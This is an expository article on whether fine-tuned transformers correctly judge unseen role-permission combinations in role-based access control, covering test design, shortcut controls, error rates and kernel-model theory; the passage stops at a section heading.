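# Compositional generalisation of role permissions in fine-tuned transformers

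## Roles, permissions and compositional generalisation

Compositional generalisation of role permissions is the ability of a language model, trained on text about who may do what in an organisation, to judge correctly whether a role has a permission when the two never occurred together in its training. The subject combines two lines of work that developed separately. Access control is a branch of computer security, while the study of how neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts began as a dispute in the philosophy of mind.

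### Role-based access control

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator gives permissions to roles and roles to people, and people get their permissions only through the roles they hold. A role is a position, such as auditor or manager. A permission is the right to carry out one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading the audit log. When someone changes jobs, the administrator swaps one role for another instead of changing individual permissions. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised RBAC in 1992. It became an American national standard in 2004, which was revised in 2012, and according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it is now the predominant model for advanced access control.

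In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) define the core of a policy as a set of pairs, each made of a permission and a role that has it. The same information fits in a permission matrix, with a row for each role, a column for each permission, and "permit" or "deny" in each cell. Their model has no negative permissions, so a "deny" is a pair missing from the set. This works for a security system, which holds the whole set, but is harder for a language model trained on a sample of the policy, because a pair missing from the sample may be either a denial or a permission that the sample left out.

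Many roles share permissions, and listing every pair by hand is wasteful. RBAC therefore allows a role hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its juniors. Mathematically the hierarchy is a partial order: it ranks some pairs of roles and leaves others unranked. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, give the inheritance rule as a union:

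A(r) = ⋃ S(r′), taken over all roles r′ ≤ r

Here S(r′) is the set of permissions that belong directly to role r′, and r′ ≤ r means that r′ is r or a role below it. The access set A(r) is everything a holder of r may do.

An office might have three roles: a clerk who may enter invoices, a manager who may approve payments, and an auditor who may read the audit log. The manager is senior to the clerk. The auditor is outside this hierarchy, as auditors usually should be.

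| Role | Enter invoices | Approve payments | Read the audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | permit | deny | deny |
| Manager | permit (inherited) | permit | deny |
| Auditor | deny | deny | permit |

The manager's access set is S(manager) ∪ S(clerk), which contains approving payments and entering invoices. It does not contain the audit log, although the title "manager" suggests full access. Determining this requires the hierarchy and the assumption that the direct grants listed above are complete, because the words "manager" and "audit log" don't establish whether a manager has access.

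Real systems also have separation-of-duty rules, which restrict the roles one person may hold or use at the same time. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier supervisor may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open drawer, but someone entitled to both roles must drop the cashier role before acting as supervisor. The problem of unseen combinations concerns the matrix, which these rules do not change.

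### Transformers and fine-tuning

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these lists, using a mechanism called attention to set how much each token contributes to another token's new list. The network then uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, typically billions of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable.

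Developers first train such a model on a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as an organisation's access rules. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. For a weight matrix W, LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, with an inner dimension of 8, together hold 65,536. Almheiri and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with LoRA. So did Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, where the models answer questions about databases for users with different roles.

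### New combinations of known parts

A model generalises compositionally when it correctly handles new combinations of parts that it learned in other combinations. In *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models*, Mannekote (2024) gives the example of a model that handles "jump left" after learning "jump" and "left" but never seeing them together. He also warns that the precise meaning of "unseen" is crucial. The best-known test sets, SCAN and COGS, differ in what they hold out from training.

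A permission is a slightly odd case of this, because understanding its parts is not enough to work out the answer, even though it looks simpler than a sentence, with only two parts and two possible answers. Someone who knows what "jump" and "left" mean, and how English combines them, can understand "jump left". But to know whether managers may enter invoices, a person needs the policy's own rule as well as an understanding of what a manager is and what entering an invoice is.

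Interest in such combinations goes back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as theories of the mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates their argument. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and vice versa. This regularity, called systematicity, needs an explanation. It would follow if the mind were a symbolic system, because such a system represents the first sentence as a relation with two slots, and whatever can fill the slots in one order can fill them in the other. A neural network need not represent "John", "Mary" and "saw" as separate parts, so it could understand the first sentence without being able to understand the second.

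Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries captures this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to do so, but it doesn't explain why all four entries are there. A model can likewise store the nine cells of the office matrix as nine unrelated facts. If it has stored only eight of them this way, it has no basis for predicting the ninth.

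The argument has a well-known weakness. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that symbolic systems have the same problem, because a machine can compute over structured strings of symbols and still fail to recombine them freely. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can build a symbolic grammar that forbids a particular permutation, but they answer that this takes an extra clause and that symbolic systems are therefore systematic by default. This defence seems fair for grammar but weaker for access policies, because policy writers may add such exceptions on purpose.

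In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, but denied that the network's design would explain the behaviour. Access control requires only the right behaviour, which here means correct decisions for role-permission pairs that were not in the training data. Their argument therefore does not predict that a fine-tuned transformer will fail on new pairs, but it does mean we cannot assume the model will succeed on them because it got neighbouring pairs right.

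The evidence on whether transformers behave this way is disputed. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge with a transformer trained across many small artificial languages. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. One colour word appeared only on its own, and the test combined it with the operations. This is similar in form to testing a held-out role-permission pair. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it.

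*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to this style of training and points out that people are also imperfect at rule-like generalisation. That is a reasonable defence of networks as models of human thinking, but a security officer judges a decision against the policy, not against human performance. In September 2026, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) still described it as unclear whether, or under what conditions, transformers generalise compositionally. It also notes that researchers have found compositional representations inside transformers, but that these do not necessarily lead to compositional behaviour.

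### Three ways for a model to meet a rule

Suppose the office wants a model to apply the rule that managers inherit the permissions of clerks. It can fine-tune the model on labelled decisions (requests marked as granted or refused) or on descriptive text, such as a staff handbook that states the rule. It can also leave the weights unchanged and include the policy in the prompt with each request.

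Almheiri and colleagues trained on labelled decisions, making four examples from each instruction in their data: a grant for the lowest role entitled to it, a grant for that role's immediate superior, a refusal for a role in the organisation that is not entitled to it, and a refusal for a role that does not exist. The examples show the consequences of inheritance, and the model has to infer the rule from them. Klisura and colleagues put the policy in the prompt, and the model has to compare the tables and columns a question needs with those the user may see. Their fine-tuned models also receive the user's permissions with every input, so they practise applying a stated policy rather than remembering one.

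The difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning shows up in what the training rewards. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, write the two objectives as

L_decl = −log p(s | c)

L_exec = −log p(y | c, x)

where c is a pointer to a rule (its name, say), s is the text of the rule, x is a particular case and y is the correct result for that case. Training lowers these quantities. Lowering L_decl makes the model better at reproducing the handbook sentence, and no decision enters into it. Lowering L_exec makes the model better at the decisions in the examples, and the wording of the rule does not enter into that. With the policy in the prompt no weight changes at all: the words of the rule are part of the input, and attention can use them directly while the model computes its answer.

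So success by one route need not carry over to another, and the experiments show large gaps. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictional chatbots and then prompted it to answer as one of them. Trained on the descriptions alone, GPT-3 acted on them in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Other experiments in the same study had better results, and larger models did better than small ones, but recalling a description remained easier than acting on it. GPT-3 is now an old model, but more recent experiments by Cook and colleagues, on Python programs and artificial grammars, also suggest that training on the text of an instruction does not by itself give a model an incentive to learn the behaviour. The models learned the behaviour when training also included worked examples for *other* instructions. One instruction could then replace up to 100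 worked examples, though the models still followed it less reliably than an instruction in the prompt. The study did not test access rules, but if the result holds for them, a model should learn a rule better from a handbook mixed with decisions about other rules than from the handbook alone.

The handbook and the decisions may also disagree. *Tell, don't show* (2023) reports toy experiments in which the descriptions in a fine-tuning set implied one behaviour and the demonstrations another. Both had an effect, but the demonstrations had the larger one. If an office changes its handbook but keeps its old access logs in the training data, the model will probably follow the logs more than the new handbook.

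*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. One test supplied facts with the name before the description, then asked for the name from the description. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt but near zero after plain fine-tuning. A preliminary test used a made-up mathematical procedure and held out some combinations of its rules from training. Prompting again did better, especially with few examples.

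However, moving the material into the prompt brought minimal improvement when the only fact available about a category was its parent category and the model had to infer everything else from that. A model given only a role's place in the hierarchy would be in much the same position.

Transfer between the routes sometimes occurs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could, in some circumstances, correctly describe themselves as risky. But each route needs its own test, because a model that recites the inheritance rule may still refuse the manager's invoice, and one that applies a policy in its prompt may have retained nothing once the policy is removed.

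### The question

Let M(r, p) be the cell of the permission matrix for role r and permission p, and let T be the set of role-permission pairs whose decisions are given in the training material. A held-out combination is a pair (r, p) outside T for which r appears in T with other permissions and p appears in T with other roles. The question is whether the fine-tuned model returns M(r, p) for such a pair.

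In the office example, one would withhold the decision on whether the manager may enter invoices and train on the other eight role-permission pairs. The model then has evidence about the manager from payments and the audit log, and evidence about entering invoices from the clerk and the auditor. It has also encountered the inheritance rule, by whichever route the test concerns. It must then answer permit or deny for the withheld pair, having learned the role and the permission separately but never seen a decision on the two together.

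## How to test unseen combinations of roles and permissions

### When a missing cell has an answer

A fair test of unseen combinations holds out only determined cells of the permission matrix, whose correct value follows from the training material together with a stated rule. If an administrator filled in every cell by tossing a coin, the visible cells would carry no information about a missing one, and no learner could expect to get it right more than half the time. With k cells missing, there are 2ᵏ ways to complete the matrix, all of which fit the visible cells equally well. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) makes the same point about tables of real numbers, which anyone can complete in infinitely many ways by writing arbitrary values into the gaps. A wrong answer on an undetermined cell is therefore no evidence that a model generalises badly.

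*The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) makes this idea precise for numerical matrices. It calls a missing entry "uniquely completable" if the observed entries determine its value. For a typical matrix, this depends on the positions of the missing and observed entries and on the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the rank is 1, every row is a multiple of a single pattern, so three non-zero entries of a 2-by-2 block determine the fourth. With a and b in the top row and c below a, the missing entry is bc/a. If the rank is unknown, the missing entry could have any value. The theorem does not carry over directly to a table of permits and denials, but whether a missing permission can be determined also depends on the assumed structure as well as the amount of data.

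An access policy gets its structure from rules, and five kinds of rule matter here. In the table, c(r) is the clearance level of role r, s(p) is the sensitivity of the resource that permission p concerns, and d is the department of a role or resource.

| Rule | When role r has permission p | How known facts fix a missing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | r or a role below it has p directly | If a junior role has p, its seniors have it; if a senior role lacks p, its juniors lack it |
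| Clearance threshold | c(r) ≥ s(p) | A role cleared for one resource may use every less sensitive one |
| Department match | d(r) = d(p) | Known permits show which roles and resources share a department |
| Written definition | as the definition lays down | "Paralegals may read whatever lawyers may read" copies the lawyer's row |
| Union of roles | (for a user) any role the user holds has p | The user's answer combines the cells of the separate roles |

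Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues (2019), in *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, write the union rule as

φ(u, p) = ⋁ᵢ (UA(u, rᵢ) ∧ PA(rᵢ, p))

where UA(u, rᵢ) is true if user u holds role rᵢ, and PA(rᵢ, p) is true if that role has permission p. The large ⋁ means "or": one suitable role is enough.

The same access decisions can imply opposite answers for an unseen combination, depending on the rule behind them. Suppose an accountant may read invoices but not source code, and a developer may read source code. If access depends on department, the developer may not read invoices, because invoices belong to the accountant's department and source code belongs to the developer's. If access depends on clearance level, the developer may read invoices, because source code requires a higher clearance than invoices do. Someone who designs a test from only labelled decisions has to state which rule applies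 or add enough decisions to rule out the alternatives.

A test that treats handbook sentences such as "only treasurers may approve payments" as denying everyone else would count some correct permits as errors, because other rules in the policy may grant the same access. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, checked sentences of this kind in five public policies against every possible request. When one of the researchers turned explicit restrictions into formal denials, 16 of 23 denied something that the policy granted elsewhere. Three language models given the same task did so in 63 of 109 cases. For 97% of the conflicting requests, access came from a rule other than the one being formalised, since the policies grant a request if any of their rules does.

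Exceptions also create undetermined cells. In *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2012) study how to recover an organisation's roles from a record of who has which permissions. They assume that any real record contains exceptions that the roles don't explain, and accept that no method will predict them. An exception is therefore a fair test item only if the training text mentions it.

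Real access logs have far larger gaps and contain only about 10% of all possible requests, according to the survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022). In a thesis on learning policies from such logs, Cotrini describes a company where French employees in three jobs always got access but no French technician had ever asked for it. We can't tell from the log whether French technicians should have access. Cotrini argues that a learner should be penalised for granting it, even if the organisation's policy also grants it, because the learner's grant was only a guess. In a test of compositional generalisation, it seems simpler to leave undetermined cells out of the score and report separately how often the model permits them.

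### An example with 64 cells

An example organisation has four departments, each with two roles and two types of resource. The only action is reading, so each permission is the right to read one type of resource. A role may read its own department's resources and no others. The matrix has 8 × 8 = 64 cells. Each department accounts for four permits, which makes 16 permits and 48 denials. In the table, P means permit, D means deny, and brackets mark the cells to hold out.

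| Role | Invoices | Bank statements | Job applications | Benefit claims | Source code | Bug reports | Contracts | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | P | (P) | D | (D) | D | D | D | D |
| Treasurer | P | P | D | D | (D) | D | (D) | D |
| Recruiter | D | D | P | (P) | D | (D) | D | D |
| Benefits officer | (D) | D | P | P | D | D | (D) | D |
| Developer | D | D | D | D | P | (P) | D | (D) |
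| Tester | (D) | D | (D) | D | P | P | D | D |
| Lawyer | D | (D) | D | D | D | D | P | (P) |
| Paralegal | D | D | (D) | D | (D) | D | P | P |

Consider first the held-out permits, one in each department. May the accountant read bank statements? Training includes the other three cells of that 2-by-2 block. The accountant may read invoices, the treasurer may read invoices, and the treasurer may read bank statements. Each permit puts a role and a resource in the same department, so

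d(accountant) = d(invoices) = d(treasurer) = d(bank statements)

and the answer is permit. The training text need not mention who works where, provided that it gives the general rule.

The 12 held-out denials come from the other 12 blocks, one from each. For example, one denial is that the accountant may not read benefit claims. The benefits officer may read both benefit claims and job applications, so both types of record belong to the same department. The accountant may not read job applications, so the accountant works in a different department and may not read benefit claims either. All the other held-out denials can be inferred in the same way.

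This leaves 48 cells for training and 16 for the test. A model that always denies gets the 12 denials right and the four permits wrong, so its accuracy is 12/16 = 75%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on permits and the accuracy on denials, is a better measure here because it gives this model (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, the same as for guessing.

A more sophisticated method gets every held-out cell right without representing departments explicitly. For each held-out cell, it finds the role whose known decisions conflict least with those of the cell's role, and copies that role's decision. The treasurer's decisions match the accountant's on every permission that the training data shows for both, while each of the other six roles differs from the accountant at least once. So the method gives the accountant the treasurer's permit for bank statements. Frank and colleagues use a similar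 step to evaluate role mining. They hold out some users, give each one the roles of the most similar user in the training data, and count the wrong cells.

I think copying from similar rows is legitimate here, since colleagues in this organisation have identical rights. But a model could get a perfect score on the 16 cells either by copying or by applying the department rule. The designer can separate the two by adding a clearance rule. Suppose bank statements are confidential and the accountant, unlike the treasurer, lacks clearance. The three neighbouring cells are still permits, but the correct answer for the accountant's cell is now deny, so copying produces a false permit. The training text must then give the clearance levels, because the decisions alone suggest the wrong answer.

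The choice of cells also has a small flaw, because the four roles that have a permit held out for testing keep one permit in training, while the other four keep two. Repeating the experiment with the two roles of every department swapped, then the two resources, then both, removes this difference. Together, the four versions hold out every cell exactly once.

### What each way of splitting the data tests

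Biologists face the same problem when they predict whether two molecules interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a scheme by Park and Marcotte that separates test pairs by whether training included both proteins, one of them or neither, and notes that typical cross-validation (repeatedly splitting the data into training and test parts) ignores this distinction. When the two members of a pair are of different kinds, there are four classes, because it matters which member was in training. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity*, which predicts links between small RNA molecules and diseases, has these four classes. Roles and permissions are also of different kinds, and a held-out combination, as defined earlier, belongs to the class in which training included both the role and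 the permission.

Applied to the 64-cell example, the possible splits differ in what is new and in how well the two simple methods do.

| Split | What is new at test | Accuracy of always denying | Accuracy of copying a similar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell from each block | the role-permission pair | 75% | 100% |
| 16 random cells | the role-permission pair | 75% on average | high, but not guaranteed |
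| Paralegal seen only in a definition | every decision about the role | 75% | no known row to compare |
| All four finance permits missing | every pairing of finance roles with finance resources | 0% | 0% |
| User who is both accountant and recruiter | the set of roles | 50% | 75% from copying either role |
| New wordings of the 48 training pairs | only the sentence | 75% | unnecessary: the answer is in training |

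Random splitting is the usual method in policy mining, where programs infer a policy from existing permissions. Cotrini and colleagues, for instance, split user-permission requests uniformly at random. In the example, holding out 16 of the 64 cells at random removes both of a given role's permits from training with probability (16 × 15)/(64 × 63), or about 6%. With eight roles, an average of about 0.48 roles per split appear in training only with denials. The training decisions no longer link such a role to its department, and its missing permits can't be inferred unless the training text also states that every role belongs to one of the four departments. A tester who splits at random therefore needs to check that the training data determine the decision in every held-out cell.

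If the training data defines the paralegal role but contains no decisions about it, the test measures whether the model can turn a description into decisions, which is not strictly a test of a held-out combination. This ability is worth measuring, but GPT-3 did badly at a similar task in the experiments with fictional chatbots, and a model could fail here for the same reason. A failure would therefore not show that the model cannot recombine roles and permissions it has learned from decisions.

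Removing the whole finance block makes the test harder because the remaining rows all suggest denial: the accountant and the treasurer are refused everything else, and every other role is refused invoices and bank statements. The correct answer follows only if the text states which department each role and resource belongs to, so this split gives better evidence that a model uses the rule. Removing only a block between two departments would be pointless, since all four answers would be denials.

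Users with several roles test whether a model can combine permissions across roles. For example, an accountant who is also a recruiter may read four types of resource, two from each role. Every role-permission pair may have appeared in training, with only the set of roles being new. *SecureLLM* (2024) addresses a related problem. It fine-tunes a model separately on each store of confidential information, then combines the weight changes that a person's permissions allow. Existing fine-tuning methods failed in this setting, where the task was to translate questions into database queries, so the paper introduced new ones. The model had to answer from the combined information, so the results are not direct evidence about permit-or-deny decisions.

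Rewording a permission from the training data does not test a new combination. A model that learned "accountants may read invoices" and correctly answers "Can someone in an accountant's job open an invoice?" has recognised a paraphrase. The designer should also check that no held-out pair's decision appears in training under another wording. *COGS* (2020) counts a combination as new only if it never occurred in training. A permission test should apply the same standard to the meaning of sentences, because a search for the exact role and resource names would miss paraphrases.

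### Controls against shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the training labels without the rule the test is meant to measure. The simplest way to check for shortcuts is to train one model with only the role as input and another with only the permission. Neither input shows whether the role and permission match, so if either model scores well, some cue in the role or the permission alone must predict the answer.

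Such cues can be strong. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) examined models that predict which drugs act on which proteins. On ordinary tests, a baseline that used only how often each protein had appeared in positive and negative pairs, with no information about the drug, performed about as well as sophisticated models. On test sets where each drug and each protein had roughly as many positive as negative pairs, such baselines fell close to chance, and the leading drug-target model tested also declined sharply.

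In the 64-cell example, every role has two permits and six denials, so a model that uses only the role can do no better than always deny. Under a clearance policy, such a model can do much better. Suppose eight roles have clearance levels 1 to 8, eight resources have the same range of levels, and access is permitted whenever the role's level is at least the resource's. A model that permits everything to roles at level 5 or above, and nothing to the others, gets 48 of 64 cells right (75%). Its balanced accuracy is also about 75%, so 75% is the role-only baseline that a model tested on this policy should beat.

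A high score from a one-sided control suggests a problem with the data, but it doesn't show whether the full model ignores part of its input. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that saw only one of the sentences did well, which showed that a full model could ignore the other. But when the researchers edited examples so that the one-sided models would fail, full models still got most of them right.

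A low score from a one-sided model does not rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) added a code word to each of two sentences, chosen so that the pair predicted the label but neither word did alone. A model given both sentences could easily use this cue, which one-sided models could not detect. The 64-cell table contains a similar cue. "Benefits officer" and "benefit claims" share a word, so a model that permits access whenever names overlap would get that cell right for the wrong reason. Neutral labels such as "Role 4" and "Resource 7" remove this cue, as long as matching numbers do not predict access.

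Neutral names also reduce the influence of what the model learned before fine-tuning. A pretrained model may predict that a chief executive has access to everything, even if the organisation's policy does not grant that access. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in tests of compositional generalisation with words that had not occurred in pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped drastically, while those of models without pretraining were not affected. This suggests that familiarity with the words had inflated the scores, though part of the drop may reflect the difficulty of learning a new word from little data.

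It seems best to run a permission test with the original names, with neutral names, and with familiar job titles assigned to unexpected departments. The model should also be tested before fine-tuning. If it already permits an accountant to read bank statements, a correct answer afterwards is weak evidence that it learned anything from the training pairs.

Another control is a rule-based oracle, an ordinary program that applies the policy's rules. A held-out cell should not count toward the score if the oracle cannot answer it. An oracle with the complete policy can confirm that the labels are correct, but confirming that the training material and the stated rule determine the answers requires an oracle restricted to those inputs.

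Finally, one training run is not enough, because fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, controlled by a number called the seed. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT and found that copies with similar scores on ordinary test data differed widely on data unlike their training set. In drug research, *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* ran each model ten times on every split, varying the seed and the division of the data. The 64-cell example needs repetition even more, since it has only four held-out permits and one mistake among them lowers balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. More seeds show how much the result varies between training runs on this policy, but a study also needs many different matrices to learn whether the result holds for policies in general.

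### Counting false permits and false denials

The two possible errors have different consequences. A false permit exposes information or lets someone act without authority, and a false denial keeps someone from doing their job. A study should report a rate for each:

false permit rate = false permits ÷ all requests the policy denies

false denial rate = false denials ÷ all requests the policy permits

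Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the false-permit and false-deny rates. A model that always denies scores only 50%, but so does a model that always permits, even though the two failures are not equally bad for security.

Which system performs better can depend on which type of error is counted. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati compared mined rules, selected in five different ways, with a learned classifier on requests that the rules covered. On one real policy, the better system changed with the type of error for four of the five selections, so reporting only one error rate could have favoured either system. They also point out that a rule set that always denies never produces a false permit.

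Policy miners often cap one type of error and minimise the other. Cotrini and colleagues chose the settings that granted the most legitimate requests while keeping the false permit rate at 5% or less. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the size of the matrix. A matrix of 1,000 roles and 1,000 permissions, with permits in 1% of its cells, has 10,000 permits and 990,000 denials. A 5% false permit rate would create 49,500 unauthorised permissions, nearly five times as many as the policy grants.

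Both rates can miss a serious fault when the test data come from an access log. In Cotrini's example of the French technicians, a learned policy granted access to all French employees but made no errors on the test part of the log, because no technician appeared there. Cotrini's remedy, universal cross-validation, also considers how many requests outside the log the policy would grant. An artificial matrix is easier to test because the designer knows all 64 cells and can test the model on each one.

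### The Governed Deduction audit

*Governed Deduction* (Shu and Lin, 2026) shows how much these controls can change a result. Shu and Lin started from the database questions and role policies of Klisura and colleagues, where a deterministic program had labelled each request as permit or deny. Each new case combines a database query, an access policy and a "transition", meaning the attempt to run the query under a particular role. Shu and Lin arranged the cases in 4,461 matched pairs with the same query and policy, but the policy permits the role in one case and denies the role in the other.

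Shu and Lin trained one classifier on the query and policy, one on the transition alone and one on all three. The classifier without the transition could not exceed 50%, because it received identical input for both cases in a pair and so had to give the same answer. They kept training and test material separate by never splitting a database between them. The training set had 2,557 pairs from 91 databases, the development set, used for choosing settings, had 976 pairs from 26, and the test set had 928 pairs (1,856 cases) from 36.

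The joint classifier's score of 99.19% on the test set is not evidence that it understood the policies, because the role names revealed the correct labels. The role was called User_1 in every permitted case and User_2, User_3 or User_4 in every denied case, so a classifier could label all 8,922 cases correctly from the name alone. This is how the classifier that saw only the transition reached 100%.

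Shu and Lin then shuffled the four names separately for each policy context, independently of the correct answer. They applied each shuffle to both the policy and the transition so that the two still matched. They retrained the classifiers with the same data split and settings.

| Model | Test accuracy with original names | Test accuracy with shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Query and policy only | 50% | 50% |
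| Transition only | 100% | 50% |
| Joint | 99.19% | 50% |
| Rule-based oracle | not reported | 100% |

The oracle's perfect score shows that the policies still determined every case after shuffling. The classifiers had the information they needed but failed to use it.

All three classifiers scored 50% by permitting every request in the test, which produced 928 false permits and no false denials. Shu and Lin had used the development set to choose the threshold above which a classifier permits a request, and picked 0.25 from the options 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the scores were all near the middle of the range, that low threshold would explain why the classifiers permitted everything, and a higher one might have made them deny everything.

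These were linear classifiers on counts of words and neighbouring word pairs, each trained once with a single seed. A linear classifier gives each word or word pair a weight and adds the weights up. To solve the shuffled version, it would have to find the role named in the transition, look up the same role in the policy and check its grants, and it is not obvious how a sum of separate weights could do this. Shu and Lin present this as an interpretation and do not claim to have proved that it is impossible. The next section covers theoretical results on additive models.

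Shu and Lin did not test any model that uses attention, so their audit can inform test design but provides no evidence for or against transformers. It also did not hold out individual role-permission pairs. Every input included the policy, and the database, with its queries and policies, was new at test. A transformer study could reuse the matched pairs and the controls, but it would need fresh data for its final test. Shu and Lin have already inspected the results on their test set and warn against using it to tune new models.

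## What theory says about unseen combinations

Simple arithmetic shows that a model that adds one score for the role to one score for the permission cannot get certain held-out permissions right, however much training data it has. A transformer can compute far more than such a sum, but one theory of neural network training predicts that some networks use only such sums for new combinations.

### What a sum of two scores can represent

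An additive model gives each role r a score a(r) and each permission p a score b(p), and permits a request if

a(r) + b(p) > 0

A clearance policy fits this form. If clearance c(r) and sensitivity s(p) are whole numbers, then c(r) ≥ s(p) exactly when c(r) − s(p) + ½ > 0. Setting a(r) = c(r) + ½ and b(p) = −s(p) therefore reproduces the whole matrix.

A department match does not fit. Suppose an accountant (score a₁) may read invoices (b₁) but not source code (b₂), while a developer (a₂) may read source code but not invoices. Whatever the scores are,

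(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) = (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

The left side adds up the two permitted cells, so it must be positive, and the right side adds up the two denied cells, so it must be zero or negative. No choice of scores satisfies both conditions.

The same contradiction rules out every policy in which two roles each have a permission that the other lacks. Every other policy has working scores, because its roles can be ranked so that each role has all the permissions of the roles below it. For these policies, a(r) can be the number of permissions r has, and b(p) can be ½ minus the smallest such number among the roles that have p. Even the small office with a clerk, a manager and an auditor cannot be ranked this way, because the clerk may enter invoices, the auditor may read the audit log, and neither has the other's permission.

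This also explains why the word-count classifiers in Shu and Lin's audit could not have solved the version with shuffled names. Each classifier adds a score for the policy text to a score for the request, so two policies that favour different users produce the same contradiction.

An additive model still gives answers for new cells under a department policy, and some of them are predictably wrong. If training shows three cells of a two-by-two block, the score of the fourth is

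score(r, p) = score(r, p′) + score(r′, p) − score(r′, p′)

Permits have positive scores and denials do not, which sometimes settles the answer.

| (r, p′) | (r′, p) | (r′, p′) | (r, p) in an additive model | (r, p) under a department match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permit | permit | permit | undetermined | permit |
| permit | permit | deny | permit | deny |
| deny | deny | permit | deny | undetermined |
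| permit | deny | permit | undetermined | deny |

The second row, the most worrying, matches the earlier question of whether a developer may read invoices, where a clearance rule and a department rule gave opposite answers. An additive model gives the same answer as the clearance rule, which is a false permit if access depends on department.

### The kernel theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove that a whole class of models can only add scores in this way when a pair is new. These are kernel models, which compare a new input x with every training input xᵢ and add up the results:

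f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K measures how similar two inputs are in the model's internal representation, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The proof assumes that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. Two requests have similarity κ₂ if they share both role and permission, κ₁ if they share only one, and κ₀ if they share neither. So all pairs of different roles start out equally similar.

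For an unseen pair (r, p), no training example shares both components. Some share the role, some share the permission and the rest share nothing, so the sum becomes

f(r, p) = κ₀A + (κ₁ − κ₀)(Aᵣ + Aₚ)

where A is the total of all the weights, Aᵣ the total for examples with role r, and Aₚ the total for examples with permission p. No term depends on the role and the permission together. A pair that did occur in training gets an extra term, (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) times its own weight, and this term lets the model fit any training matrix at all. A kernel model can therefore fit a department policy perfectly in training and still treat every new pair additively.

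In the 64-cell example, with permits coded as +1, denials as −1 and no negative similarities, solving for the weights gives all 16 held-out cells a score below zero. The model gets all 48 training cells right, but on the held-out cells it does no better than a model that always denies.

Lippl and Stachenfeld's general theorem covers inputs with more components. The model then adds up a value for each component and for each combination of components that occurred in training. This matters for permissions because a permission consists of an action and a resource. Suppose training shows that the accountant may *edit* bank statements but never shows whether the accountant may *read* them. The model has already seen the pair "accountant, bank statements", and the value it learned for that pair can extend the department match to reading. To make the pair new, a tester has to withhold every action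 by that role on that resource.

Even where a sum would be correct, the model may not learn it exactly. Part of its fit to the training data goes through the terms for whole pairs, which are missing at test, and Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one family of tasks, where the target is the sum of two values centred on zero, the answers for new pairs equal the right answers multiplied by

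m = qS / (1 + (q − 2)S)

where q is the number of values that training shows in combination with all others, and S is the share of the representation that encodes each component on its own. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 for q = 1 and 0.89 for q = 4. Shrinking a score does not change its sign, so this effect alone would not turn a permit into a denial, though it moves every decision closer to the threshold.

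### How far the kernel theory applies to a fine-tuned transformer

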